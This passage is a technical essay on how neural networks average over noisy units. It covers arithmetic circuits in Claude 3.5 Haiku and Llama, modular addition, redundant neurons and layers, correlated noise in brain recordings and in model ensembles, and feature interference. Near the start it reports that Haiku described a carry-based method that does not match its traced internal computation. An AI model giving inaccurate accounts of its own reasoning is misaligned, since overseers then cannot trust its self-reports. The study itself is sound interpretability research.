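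The rough size already distinguishes 95 from 85, so this method does not need a separate step for carrying the one. When the researchers asked Haiku how it had found the answer, its output described the school method, including the carry, but that explanation does not match the paths they had traced.

Detecting a sum of 5 however it arises requires an intermediate layer of features for particular pairs of digits, because a neuron adds up its inputs before applying its nonlinearity. Suppose a neuron received one contribution from each number and was active, with a positive total input, for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. These two totals add up to the same amount as the totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, since the same four contributions are involved. At least one of the latter totals must therefore be positive, so the neuron would also respond to a sum of 4 or 6.

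The team tested the account by changing features inside Haiku. Suppressing the feature for a number ending in 6 disrupted the last-digit path but left the rough path mostly intact, and Haiku confidently answered 98. Suppressing the feature for a number ending in 9 gave 91. Pushing the feature for the pair 6 and 9 in the negative direction spread the predictions over a range of about five numbers. In each case the answer stayed close to 95 but lost its exact last digit, as one would expect if a separate path supplies that digit. Doubling the remaining digit does not explain both wrong answers, because 9 + 9 ends in 8, which matches 98, but 6 + 6 ends in 2, which would give 92 rather than 91.

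A cleaner test used text with no plus sign. The feature for 6 and 9 is also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the first volume was 1959, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995, and Haiku correctly predicts that year. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

These experiments are good evidence that the last digit has its own path, but the division into two paths is a simplification, because the rough path contains features of several precisions. Lindsey and colleagues also caution that their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that even then it captures a small fraction of what the model does.

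Llama 3.1 8B seems to combine more pieces of partial information about a number. According to Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, layer 18 of the model represents a number by its remainders after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100, each as a position on a circle. For example, 17 has the remainders 1, 2, 7 and 17. To add two numbers, the layer adds their remainders on each circle separately.

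The circle for 100 could in principle identify every number below 100 by itself, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on it. They are 36 degrees apart on the circle for 10 and opposite each other on the circle for 2. Goodfire suggests that the smaller circles help separate numbers that are hard to tell apart on the largest one, but considers this an open question.

The same layer helps with months. For six months after August, it adds 8 and 6 to get 14, which the model then converts to February. Goodfire could change the predicted month by moving the activations along the circles, but only after making the circles many times larger than normal. The intervention shows that the circles can control the answer, but it shows less about how much the model relies on them at their normal size.

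### Modular addition in small networks

Circular signals like these are easier to study in small networks trained to do clock arithmetic. In *modular addition*, the answer is the remainder when a + b is divided by a fixed number M. On a twelve-hour clock, M is 12, so 9 + 5 gives 2.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained networks with one hidden layer of 512 neurons on this task with M = 23. The network gives every possible answer c a score and outputs the answer with the highest one. After training, the weights of each neuron followed a cosine wave. A neuron with frequency q and phase φ has the weight

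cos(2πqj/M + φ)

for the input number j, up to a constant factor, and its weight for the answer j is the same cosine with the phase doubled to 2φ.

In a small example with the clock, three such neurons work together. Each has frequency 1, so an hour corresponds to 30 degrees, and each squares its total input. For 2 + 2, the neuron with phase 0 receives cos 60° + cos 60° = 1, which squares to 1. Its output weight is cos 120° = −0.5 for the answer 4 and cos 0° = 1 for the answer 0, so it scores the wrong answer, 0, higher than the right answer, 4.

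| Phase | Activation | Contribution to 4 (right) | Contribution to 0 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | −0.5 | 1 |
| 60° | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 120° | 4 | 4 | −2 |
| Sum | | 3 | −1.5 |

The second neuron scores both answers equally. Even so, the sum favours 4, and 4 also beats the other ten hours.

In general, a neuron's contribution to the score of c is proportional to

cos²(πq(a − b)/M) × [cos(2πq(a + b − c)/M) + 2 cos(2πqc/M + 2φ) + cos(2πq(a + b + c)/M + 4φ)].

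The first cosine inside the brackets is the signal, which is largest when c is the right answer. The other two are unwanted, and one of them is twice as large as the signal. Only the unwanted terms depend on the phase φ. With phases of 0, 60 and 120 degrees, each unwanted term sums to exactly zero because its three copies are a third of a cycle apart.

Random phases cancel less completely than evenly spread ones, leaving an average error that shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the number of neurons. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a ReLU network with random phases still gives the right answer with a probability that approaches 1 as N grows. In the networks that He and colleagues trained, the phases were spread nearly evenly.

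He and colleagues describe the mechanism as majority voting, which is a little misleading because only one of the three neurons in the example gives 4 a score above 0. The answer comes from the weighted sum, in which the errors cancel and the signals add up.

The exact response of each neuron matters little. After training with ReLU, He et al. replaced it with |x|, x² or x⁴, and accuracy stayed at 100%. When they used x or x³ instead, accuracy fell to about 4%, the level of guessing. ReLU(x) equals half of x plus half of |x|, and evenly spread phases cancel the part proportional to x, so the network relies on the |x| part.

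### Adding frequencies to widen the margin

Once the phases have cancelled, the neurons of frequency q give the answer c a score proportional to cos(2πq(a + b − c)/M). The right answer scores 1. For M = 113 and q = 1, the neighbouring answers score cos(2π/113), or about 0.9985, so the margin is only about 0.0015.

Any other single frequency has the same problem. Because 113 is prime, changing the frequency only rearranges the possible answers around the same circle, so some wrong answer is always next to the right one. With frequency 56, for example, numbers two apart nearly coincide, although numbers one apart are nearly opposite each other.

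Summing over frequencies helps because a wrong answer that scores close to the right one at one frequency usually scores much lower at another. With a single frequency, the best wrong answer falls short by about 0.0015. With frequencies 1 and 11 together, it falls short by about 0.165, roughly a hundred times as much. With all 56 frequencies, the right answer scores 56 and every wrong answer scores −0.5. Part of this gain comes from adding more scores, but the margin per frequency also rises, to about 0.08 with two frequencies and about 1 with all 56.

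These figures leave out the squared cosine at the start of the formula, which weakens the signal when a and b are about half a cycle apart. For M = 113, frequency 1 and two inputs that differ by 56, it reduces the signal to about 0.02% of its full strength. Other frequencies are weak for other pairs, so a network with many frequencies always has some strong signals. The squared cosine still leaves false peaks at 2a and 2b, as He and colleagues showed. With all frequencies and balanced phases, the score of c is proportional to a sum that starts at −1 and gains M/2 if c is a + b, M/4 if c is 2a, and another M/4 if c is 2b, all in clock arithmetic.

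For 3 + 10 with M = 23, the right answer, 13, scores 10.5. The wrong answers 6 and 20 each score 4.75, and all others score −1. Averaging over more phases would not remove the peaks at 6 and 20, but they don't change the network's answer, which is the number with the highest score. Training also scales up all the scores, so nearly all the probability goes to 13.

Networks differ in how many frequencies they use. In the network He and colleagues studied, the 512 neurons used all 11 possible frequencies, and *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports a similarly even spread in a generalised version of the task. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) kept or removed the strongest frequencies in networks trained with M = 31 and found that these networks relied on a small set. One of the two learning rules it compared spread this reliance over more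 frequencies. Both results fit the calculation above, since a few well-chosen frequencies give a usable margin and extra ones make it safer.

### Interchangeable groups of neurons

Modular addition has an exact answer and a known formula. In networks trained on photographs, researchers can instead test for averaging by removing neurons. In *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks* (2021), Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues kept a random subset of neurons in the last hidden layer, set the others to zero, and measured accuracy without retraining.

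In a layer of 512 neurons trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, about 100 random neurons were enough to classify the training images almost perfectly. For CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, about 200 of 1,024 neurons were enough. A linear map could also reconstruct the whole layer's activations from subsets of this size with an R² close to 1, and the small remaining errors were almost uncorrelated. Doimo and colleagues call such a subset a *clone*.

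Beyond this size, adding more neurons reduced the error rate on new images roughly as averaging would. The subset's error rate approached that of an ensemble of 20 separately trained networks, and the gap shrank as one over the square root of the subset's size. Averaging independent errors reduces their typical size at the same rate, but an error rate is a different quantity, so the match is only suggestive. The nearly uncorrelated reconstruction errors are more direct evidence of averaging.

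These experiments show that large random groups of neurons carry nearly the same information, possibly in different mixtures. They do not show that individual neurons have duplicates, although *Redundancy as a Structural Information Principle for Learning and Generalization* (2025) summarises the result as groups of nearly identical neurons. The same paper cites work on *diffuse redundancy*, which found that using only a random sample of the neurons in a pretrained network's intermediate layers hardly reduced accuracy on later tasks.

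Not every network develops this redundancy. The clones did not appear when Doimo and colleagues stopped training early or trained without weight decay, a penalty on large weights. They also did not appear in a network trained on ImageNet, a much larger and more varied collection of photographs, even with 8,192 neurons in the last layer. That network still misclassified about 8% of its training images. A layer seems to develop interchangeable groups only after it has enough neurons to fit the training data, and language models, which don't predict their training text perfectly, may not reach that point.

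### Averaging across layers

Language models may instead average over layers. Since every layer adds to the residual stream, many layers could make small, imperfect versions of the same correction. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) examines depth. Three of its authors, Liu, Liu and Gore, had earlier linked loss to width.

They considered three ways in which a model might use its layers, with different predictions:

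1. Each layer might build more abstract features from those of the layer before. Some inputs should then need fewer layers than others, and extra layers should add new types of features.
2. The layers might follow a smooth path in small steps. Successive changes should then point in similar directions, and in a fully trained network with L layers the part of the loss due to limited depth should typically fall as 1/L³.
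3. The layers might all estimate the same overall change, each contributing a share of 1/L. If their errors are independent, the error of the sum falls as 1/√L. Near its minimum the loss grows with the square of the error, so the depth-related part falls as 1/L.

In Pythia-410m, the first and last layers turned the activation vector by almost 90 degrees, while most middle layers turned it by similar small angles. This held for 99.6% of tokens, and most of the exceptions checked were the first tokens of documents. Deeper Pythia models made smaller changes per layer, but successive changes were only weakly correlated, which is evidence against the vector following a smooth path.

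The relationship between loss and depth is also consistent with averaging. Using about 200 results from the Chinchilla models, Liu and colleagues estimated that the depth-related part of the loss falls with depth L as 1/L^1.2. The exponent has an uncertainty of 0.3, so it is compatible with the value of 1 that averaging predicts and far from 3. In small test networks, however, a smooth path also gave an exponent near 1 before training had finished. The researchers conclude that averaging is the likely explanation, but they can't exclude other mechanisms.

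Averaging would also help explain why language models often tolerate the deletion or reordering of layers, a finding that Liu and colleagues cite from earlier work. Removing one of 20 similar layers would remove only about a twentieth of their joint correction. But later layers could also compensate for the deletion by changing their own output. Measuring only accuracy after a deletion does not distinguish these explanations.

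The middle layers may not all do the same job. Liu and colleagues gave Pythia-12b the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it should continue with "Seattle". They corrupted the input vectors for "The Space Needle" so that the prediction failed, then restored one activation vector at a time from a normal run. Restoring a vector in one group of layers helped retrieve information about the landmark, and restoring one in a later group helped extract the city. Within each group, the effect fluctuated from layer to layer, which suggests that the information is spread over the group. If so, a deeper model may have more layers for each job, with the averaging happening within each group.

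## When units share their errors

Averaging over units, wires or layers makes a network precise only if their errors are mostly independent. This is why von Neumann shuffled the wires in his bundles. In real networks many units receive the same inputs, so one misleading input can push them all in the same direction. The damage depends on how strongly the errors correlate, but even more on whether the shared error resembles a change in the quantity the units represent.

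### The ceiling on an average

Suppose N units estimate the same value. Each has an error of typical size σ, and the errors of any two units have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 that they always coincide. The variance of the sum of the errors has two parts: N variances of σ² each, and a covariance of ρσ² for each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs. Taking the mean divides this total by N², which gives

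σ²[1/N + (1 − 1/N)ρ].

When ρ = 0, this reduces to the averaging law. When ρ is positive, the variance levels off at ρσ² as the number of units grows. One can think of each error as the sum of a shared part with variance ρσ² and a private part with variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging shrinks the private parts but leaves the shared part unchanged.

The *effective number* of units is the number of independent units that would give an equally precise mean. It equals

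N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ],

which never exceeds 1/ρ.

| Units | ρ = 0.001 | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.9 | 9.2 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 91 | 50 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 91 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 909 | 99 | 10.0 |

In the previous section, the mean of 1,600 units, each with a typical error of 5, rounded to 95 in all but about one case in 16,000. If the units' errors have a correlation of just 0.01, the typical error of the mean rises from 0.125 to about 0.52, and rounding gives the wrong number about a third of the time. Adding more units would barely help, because at this correlation the typical error of the mean cannot fall below 0.5.

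If some pairs correlate more than others, the formula still holds with ρ as the average over all pairs.

### A puzzle about monkeys

Neuroscientists came to this formula while trying to explain why a single neuron in a monkey's visual cortex can often detect a subtle change in a picture about as well as the monkey can. If the brain averaged thousands of neurons with independent errors, the monkey should do far better than any one of them.

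Zohary, Shadlen and Newsome (1994), in *Correlated neuronal discharge rate and its implications for psychophysical performance*, recorded pairs of neurons simultaneously while repeatedly showing monkeys the same stimulus. When one neuron of a pair fired more than usual, the other tended to do so too. These *noise correlations* averaged only 0.12, but this limits a plain average of such neurons, however many, to the precision of about eight independent ones. Averaging a hundred neurons comes within 7% of this limit, and averaging a million would still leave a typical error about 35% as large as a single neuron's.

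Shadlen and Newsome suggested from these numbers that accuracy stops improving beyond about 100 neurons, according to Abbott and Dayan's *The Effect of Correlated Variability on the Accuracy of a Population Code* (1999). Later studies of the cortex usually found average correlations between 0.01 and 0.2, according to a review by Kohn, Coen-Cagli and colleagues, *Correlations and Neuronal Population Information* (2016). For a plain average, correlations in this range limit accuracy to that of 5 to 100 independent neurons.

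In *Neural correlations, population coding and computation*, Averbeck, Latham and Pouget describe a model in which no correlation between neurons exceeds 0.1. Ignoring the correlations changes the estimated information in a pair of neurons by less than 1%, but overstates the information in a few thousand neurons almost 25-fold.

### Subtracting the shared part

A plain average is often a poor way to read a population. The two units from the earlier example have triangular tuning curves that peak at tilts of 40 and 60 degrees, and both output 0.5 for an edge at 50 degrees. If a brighter picture raises both outputs to 0.6, and the tilt is known to lie between the two peaks, unit 1 alone would indicate a tilt of 48 degrees and unit 2 alone a tilt of 52. The difference between the outputs is still 0, which is correct for 50 degrees. Taking the difference removes the shared error and keeps the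 signal, because one output falls and the other rises as the edge tilts further.

If each unit has the earlier error of σ = 0.1 and the errors are independent, the two units together locate the tilt to within 1.4 degrees. A correlation of 0.5 between the errors improves this to 1.0 degree. If both outputs rose with the tilt instead, the same correlation would worsen it to 1.7 degrees.

Abbott and Dayan worked out what happens in a large population where every pair has the same correlation. If N is large, the Fisher information available to the best decoder is approximately

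N × (variance of the slopes) / [σ²(1 − ρ)],

where the slopes are those of the units' tuning curves at the current value. The information keeps growing with N as long as the slopes differ. It also grows with ρ, because a stronger correlation at the same σ leaves less private error in each unit. Only if all the slopes are equal does the ceiling of 1/ρ independent units return.

The slopes need not have opposite signs. Suppose half the units have a slope of 0.04 and half a slope of 0.06, with ρ = 0.1. By the exact version of the formula, 1,000 such units are equivalent to about 52 independent ones, and 10,000 to about 440. With identical slopes, both figures would be about 10. The decoder has to add the outputs of the steeper units and subtract those of the shallower ones to achieve this gain. If it averages all the outputs instead, both figures stay at about 10.

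Noise correlation therefore needs to be compared with *signal correlation*, which measures how similarly two units respond to changes in the represented quantity. Hu, Zylberberg and Shea-Brown (2013), in *The sign rule and beyond*, proved that if the two correlations have opposite signs for every pair of units, the population carries more information than it would with independent errors. If the signs are the same, noise correlations reduce the information, but the proof covers this case only when they are weak.

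The brain mostly has the harmful combination, because neurons with similar tuning tend to have the strongest positive noise correlations. Kohn and colleagues explain the problem by lining up the neurons by preferred value, so that their activity forms a hill whose peak marks the estimate. Noise that only neighbours share can distort the hill and shift its peak, whereas noise that all neurons share equally raises and lowers the hill but leaves the peak in the same place.

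Theorists disagreed about whether noise shared between neighbouring units limits the information a population can carry. In Abbott and Dayan's model, the information still grew in proportion to the number of units. *The effect of correlations on the Fisher information of population codes* instead found that strong positive correlations of this type make it level off. The two models differ in how the range of preferences over which units share noise changes as the population grows. Abbott and Dayan let each unit share noise with a fixed number of neighbours, so the range narrows as units are packed more densely. If the range stays fixed, each unit shares noise with more of the others as the population grows, and Abbott and Dayan's own formula also levels off.

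### Noise that looks like a change in the signal

No decoder can detect noise that alters the units' outputs exactly as a real change in the input would. Suppose the eye sends all the units the same slightly wrong tilt, with a random error of variance ε. An edge at 50 degrees then sometimes produces exactly the outputs that an edge at 51 degrees should produce, and no way of combining those outputs can reveal the error.

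A tilt error of δ changes the output of unit i by fᵢ′δ, where fᵢ′ is the slope of its tuning curve. The covariance between units i and j therefore increases by ε fᵢ′fⱼ′. For the whole population, this adds the matrix ε f′f′ᵀ to the covariance, where f′ is the list of slopes. The effect on the information follows from adding two errors. If the units would otherwise carry information I, their best estimate has a variance of 1/I. The error in the input adds ε, and the inverse of the total is

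1 / (1/I + ε) = I / (1 + εI).

This stays below 1/ε no matter how large I becomes. In the tilt example, 100 units with independent errors locate the edge to within 0.2 degrees. If the input is typically off by 1 degree, the total error is about 1.02 degrees with 100 units and about 1 degree with 10,000.

Moreno-Bote and colleagues (2014), in *Information-limiting correlations*, concluded that only this pattern, which they call *differential correlations*, imposes a limit on information. Reducing other correlations may not increase the information. The original proof covered only certain types of noise. Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki (2026), in *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise*, extended it to increasingly large samples from one fixed population, which is the situation in most recordings.

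Differential correlations can be tiny. Suppose the input is off by 0.2 degrees instead of 1. This moves each output by only 0.01, a tenth of the unit's private error. The noise correlation between two units is then about 0.01 if their slopes are equal and about −0.01 if their slopes are opposite. If half the slopes are positive and half negative, the average correlation is practically zero, yet the population cannot locate the edge to better than 0.2 degrees, however many units it has. A uniform correlation of 0.5 sets no such limit in the same population. The average correlation that Zohary and colleagues measured is therefore not enough to tell whether the brain has reached a limit of this kind.

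Some noise of this type is unavoidable. *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations* points out that cortical neurons get their input from a smaller population and inherit its noise along with its signal. A later stage can make the information easier to read, but it cannot contain more than it receives. Averbeck and colleagues argue on similar grounds that information in the brain must eventually level off as the number of neurons grows. They leave open how many neurons that takes and whether the level is well below what the senses supply.

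### Large recordings for and against a limit

Until recently, researchers could not record enough neurons at once to test this. In *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations*, Kafashan, Jaffe and colleagues (2021) recorded 273 to 386 neurons at a time in the primary visual cortex of mice watching moving stripes. They measured how well a linear decoder could distinguish between directions of movement.

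Each added neuron contributed less information than the one before. The researchers then shuffled the trials, combining one neuron's response from one showing of a stimulus with another neuron's response from a different showing. Shuffling preserves each neuron's own noise but breaks the correlations between neurons. In the shuffled data, information grew linearly with the number of neurons, so the correlations had caused the slowdown.

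To estimate the limit, Kafashan and colleagues fitted the formula I/(1 + εI), with I proportional to the number of neurons. They predicted that tens of thousands of neurons, out of the hundreds of thousands in that part of the brain, would carry 95% of the available information about direction. This is a long extrapolation, because if 20,000 neurons carry 95%, the same formula implies that a typical recording of about 330 neurons reached only about a quarter of the limit.

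Moosavi and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about the same brain area. They analysed recordings of 17,631 to 21,469 neurons from each of five mice looking at stripes tilted by 43 to 47 degrees. The strongest patterns of shared noise overlapped with the signal, but enough of the signal lay along directions with little noise that information kept growing as neurons were added. In one mouse it grew roughly as N^0.52, so doubling the number of neurons would add about 43% more information, compared with 100% for independent neurons.

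They also criticise the earlier evidence for a limit. A curve that levels off can fit data from a limited range of population sizes even if the true curve keeps rising. Another common method, which first reduces the data to a few dimensions, showed a limit in simulated data that had none. These are good objections to inferring a limit from a fitted curve. But the claim of unlimited growth is also an extrapolation, since it assumes that the regularities in 20,000 neurons continue in much larger populations.

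A third method avoids fitting a growth curve. Le and Wei (2026), in *Split-trial analysis reveals the information capacity of neural population codes*, divide the recorded neurons into two halves and decode the stimulus from each separately. Errors that all neurons share affect both halves, while private errors differ between them, so the covariance of the two decoding errors estimates the variance of the shared error.

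The shared error was about 0.8 degrees in recordings of more than 10,000 neurons from the mouse visual cortex, and about 8 degrees in the cells that track which way a mouse's head is pointing. The larger figure fits a common model of those cells, in which noise moves the whole hill of activity around a ring. In the assessment published with the study, the journal eLife called the evidence for the method's robustness incomplete and mentioned concerns about bias.

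A shared error of 0.8 degrees in 10,000 neurons is also compatible with precision that grows slowly without limit, because the shared error could still shrink in a larger population. The recordings consistently show that these neurons are only as precise as a far smaller number of independent ones, but not whether precision has a ceiling. Panzeri and colleagues add that shared errors have a weaker effect when neurons differ in their tuning and correlations, because the noise is then less likely to have the same shape as the signal.

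### When strong correlations help

Positive correlations between the errors of similar units are harmful, but strong ones can help. Suppose unit 1 has a slope of 0.05 per degree and unit 2 a slope of 0.01, each with an error of σ = 0.1. The table gives the pair's Fisher information and the smallest typical error in degrees.

| Noise correlation | Information | Smallest error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.26 | 1.96 |
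| 0.2 | 0.25 | 2.00 |
| 0.38 | 0.26 | 1.96 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 1.41 |

Unit 2's response depends only weakly on the tilt, so when the correlation is high, it mainly measures the noise it shares with unit 1. A decoder can use it to subtract most of that noise from unit 1's response and lose only a little signal. When the correlation is low, the units share too little noise for this to help. For the same reason, Kafashan and colleagues kept neurons in their analysis that had no appreciable tuning.

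Mahuas, Buffet and colleagues (2024), in *Strong, but not weak, noise correlations are beneficial for population coding*, developed this into a general theory. For weak correlations, they derived an approximate threshold of

ρ* = βρₛ,

where ρₛ is the signal correlation and β is at most 1. Positive noise correlations above the threshold add information, and those below it remove some. The threshold falls when the units are more reliable or differ more in their reliability.

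They tested the theory on pairs of neighbouring cells in a rat's retina, using three films. The noise correlations between the cells were similar for all three, but the signal correlations depended on the film. For a flickering checkerboard, the noise correlations generally reduced the information. For moving disks, they increased it, although noise and signal correlations had the same sign. For drifting stripes, they reduced it in some pairs and increased it in others.

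The researchers also built a model of 49 cells from recordings of a mouse's retina and used it to decode checkerboards with squares of different sizes. Noise correlations nearly doubled the information about small and medium squares and reduced the information about the largest ones by less than 10%. A large square affects many neighbouring cells in the same way, as shared noise does, while fine detail makes neighbours respond differently.

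All these comparisons hold each cell's total noise constant, so a stronger correlation means less private noise. They do not imply that adding shared noise to an existing population would improve it.

### Shared errors in artificial networks

The theory applies even though an ordinary trained network gives nearly identical activations each time it receives the same input. Azeredo da Silveira and Rieke (2021), in *The geometry of information coding in correlated neural populations*, define noise as whatever varies while the stimulus stays the same, and point out that it may be entirely deterministic, for example interference from unrelated activity. In a language model, one can hold a feature's value fixed, vary the rest of the text, and check whether the units' errors rise and fall together.

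Such correlations are likely, because units in one layer receive the same activations and are trained on the same data. In an earlier example, an English recipe produced a false French reading of 2.4. If a hundred units measure French along similar directions, their readings will all be too high on that recipe, and the average will be as wrong as any one of them. A later layer with a separate reading for cooking can still subtract the error, much as taking the difference between two units removed the effect of a brighter picture.

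Other errors resemble ε f′f′ᵀ. Suppose an early layer misclassifies an English text full of French names as French and passes on exactly the activations that a French text would produce. Every later unit then receives the same wrong information. Widening the later layers would make their estimate of the language more precise but not more accurate. Correcting the error would require another source of evidence, such as a connection that bypasses the early layer.

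The "@@" illusion in Claude 3.5 Haiku disrupted several counting heads at once, so their errors had a shared cause. Additional heads of the same design would probably have produced the same error.

The measured correlation between units' errors also depends on what counts as an error. Doimo and colleagues found almost uncorrelated errors when they reconstructed a layer from random groups of its own neurons. This shows that averaging over more neurons gives a better estimate of what the layer represents, but the layer may still represent the image incorrectly. If earlier layers have encoded a dog as a cat, every group may reproduce that error.

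Le and Wei's method could distinguish these cases. One would split a layer in half, train a decoder on each half to estimate a known property of the input, and compare the decoders' errors on new inputs. If the errors had a high covariance, adding similar units to the layer would be unlikely to help much. The labels would have to be accurate, since a mistake in a label would appear as an error shared by both halves.

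#### Retrained copies and different models

Retraining a network from a different random start can change the errors that are due to chance, but not those due to the training data or the design. The formula for the effective number of units also applies here, with N as the number of copies. If the errors of any two copies had a correlation of 0.6, five copies would be equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, and adding more copies would never raise that number above 1.7.

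The groups of neurons that Doimo and colleagues tested came close to the error rate of an ensemble of 20 separately trained networks, so averaging within a wide layer apparently removes much of the same chance variation as averaging across networks. The ensemble's remaining mistakes probably come mostly from causes that the networks share, because 20 independent sets of mistakes would largely cancel.

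The same problem arises when people combine the answers of different language models. Suppose three models are each wrong on 10% of yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong on 2.8%, as in von Neumann's calculation. If instead half of each model's errors come from a false claim that all three learned from the same source, and the rest are independent, the majority is wrong on about 5.8%. Adding more models with the same weakness cannot bring this rate below 5%. All three models give the same wrong answer on about 5% of questions, compared with 0.1% if their errors were independent. Agreement between models is therefore much weaker evidence that their answer is right when they share sources.

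Using models from different companies helps only if the models differ in what causes their errors. Models with different architectures may still repeat the same false claim if they were all trained on it, and training copies of one architecture on different evidence may avoid this. For the same reason, a less accurate model can improve a vote if it fails on different questions from the others.

#### What dropout changes

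Dropout switches off random units during training, so the network learns to tolerate errors that are independent by design. It can do this with redundant codes like those of Marshall and Kirchner or Judd and Munro.

This protection does not work when a misleading input affects all the units together. If ten units detect French from the same names, dropping any three leaves seven that make the same mistake. To prepare a network for such inputs, training would have to vary the shared cause, for example by including English texts with French names and French texts without them. The units could then learn to use evidence that the names do not affect, such as grammar and common words.

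## When interfering features add up instead of cancelling

Overlapping feature directions can also produce errors that don't average out. In the earlier example with m = 4,096 dimensions and k = 64 active features, the interference in a reading is typically √(k/m) = 0.125 if the overlaps have independent signs. If they all have the same sign, it is typically k/√m = 1, which is as large as the signal.

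The second figure is √k times the first, so alignment matters more when more features are active. How much the overlaps cancel depends on which features are active together.

### Random sets and worst-case sets

Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved two limits on k that differ by the same gap, for a decoder with a bias and a ReLU. The limit is of order m/log n when features are active at random, but only of order √m if the decoder has to work for every possible set of active features.

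The proof for random sets begins with the bias. It subtracts the average interference and a further 1/2, so the decoder can misjudge a feature only if the interference strays from its average by at least 1/2. This deviation is a sum of independent terms, none larger than the largest overlap μ. If the directions are evenly spread, the variance of the sum is at most k/m. Bernstein's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how often such a sum strays far from its average. Adding up the limits for all n features shows that the probability of any mistake is at most

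2n · e^(−1/(8k/m + 4μ/3)).

To keep this small as n grows, both k/m and μ have to shrink like 1/log n.

The proof for every set has no probabilities in it. For a given feature, it compares the two most misleading inputs. In one, the feature is absent and the k features with the largest positive overlaps are active. In the other, the feature is present along with the k − 1 features whose overlaps are most negative. A bias can separate these inputs only if the 2k − 1 overlaps have a total size below 1. If every overlap has size μ, this means

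(2k − 1)μ < 1.

Since μ cannot be much smaller than 1/√m, k can be at most about √m/2. This limit is exact only if some feature has enough overlaps of each sign to build both inputs. Ivanitskiy and colleagues therefore also proved that, when all overlaps have the same magnitude and n > m + 1, at most one feature can have a very uneven mix of positive and negative overlaps.

The random-case limit is well above the worst-case limit only in very wide layers. With 4,096 dimensions, 100,000 features and the smallest possible overlaps, the worst-case limit is 33 active features. The random-case theorem guarantees only about 20 on average for a 1% chance of failure, because its inequalities overestimate the risk. With a million dimensions and the same number of features per dimension, the worst-case limit is about 510 and the random-case limit is about 5,400.

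Worst-case interference is much higher for ordinary random directions, because their overlaps vary in size. Among 100,000 of them in 4,096 dimensions, the largest overlaps with a given feature are about 0.06. Eight active features chosen for their large overlaps can produce a false reading of 0.5, and 17 can produce a reading of 1.

### When related features occur together

Real text lies between these cases. Words such as "guitar", "album" and "band" occur together far more often than they would by chance, but nobody chose them to cause errors in the network.

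Suppose the 64 active features all belong to one topic, and any two of them have a dot product of 0.1. The readings then change in three ways:

- Features from unrelated topics have a typical interference of 0.34 instead of 0.125. With the threshold of 0.6 used earlier, about 3,800 of 100,000 such features would cause false alarms, compared with 0.08 on average before.
- Each active feature reads 1 + 63 × 0.1 = 7.3, because the others reinforce it.
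- An inactive feature of the same topic, with the same overlaps, reads 6.4.

The topic has become much easier to detect, but it is harder to tell which of its features are present. A threshold of 7 would work for this input but would miss any feature that appears alone. To benefit from the reinforcement, a network has to adjust its feature directions to match the correlations in the data.

A small example shows how this can work perfectly. Suppose every text about a dog or a cat is also about a pet, every text about a pet is about one of these two animals, and no text is about both. A layer with two dimensions can store the three features along

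- dog: (0.41, 0.71)
- cat: (0.41, −0.71)
- pet: (0.82, 0).

Each direction has a squared length of 2/3. The dot product is 1/3 between pet and either animal, and −1/3 between dog and cat. When a text is about a pet dog, the dog reading is 2/3 from the dog feature plus 1/3 from the pet feature, which adds up to 1. The cat reading is 0 because the −1/3 from dog cancels the 1/3 from pet. Interference supplies the 1/3 that the dog reading would otherwise lack, and the decoder needs neither a bias nor a ReLU.

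This works because the data are *low-rank*, meaning the values of many features depend on a few underlying quantities. Here the pet value is always the sum of the other two, so each text's three values fit in two dimensions. The best linear decoder for such data projects each list of feature values onto the m directions along which the training data vary most, a method called principal component analysis.

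#### When the correlations break

The same layer makes mistakes on texts that do not follow the pattern.

| Text about | Dog reading | Cat reading | Pet reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pet dog | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A police dog that is not a pet | 0.67 | −0.33 | 0.33 |
| A pet rabbit | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

For a linear decoder of this type, the error is the part of the list of feature values that lies outside the space spanned by the training data. In each of the last two rows, the squared errors add up to 1/3. If 10% of new texts break the pattern in these ways, the average squared error per text is about 0.033. A threshold of 1/2 still gives the right yes-or-no answers, but the nearest reading is 0.17 from the threshold instead of 0.5. Prieto and colleagues likewise point out that interference no longer lines up fully with the signal if correlations in new data differ from those in training.

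### Ten thousand words in a narrow layer

Prieto and colleagues tested whether networks learn such arrangements from real text. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, after excluding very common words such as prepositions. They divided the text into blocks of 20 lines or paragraphs and recorded which words occurred in each block as a list of ones and zeros. A network like that of Elhage and colleagues had to compress each list into m dimensions and reproduce it with a bias and a ReLU. The words are the features, so the researchers knew exactly what the network had to store.

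With 200 dimensions, related words formed clusters, such as verbs, proper names or sports terms. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions, but training with weight decay, which here penalises the total squared length of the feature directions, brought them back. Filtering out interference with a ReLU requires directions of length about 1, so storing n features this way takes a total squared length of about n. The linear solution for low-rank data has a total of only m. This is 2 instead of 3 in the pet example, and would be 800 instead of 10,000 for 10,000 words in 800 dimensions. Weight decay therefore favours arrangements in which related features support each other, as does a narrow layer.

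The directions for the twelve months formed a circle, because in Wikipedia January occurs more often with February and December than with August. A linear decoder recovered the months with an R² of 0.98, although none of their directions were at right angles to each other. "Christmas" lay near "December", so a text containing "December" had a higher reading for "Christmas". In a text that mentioned every month, the months' contributions to that reading almost cancelled and did not produce a false "Christmas".

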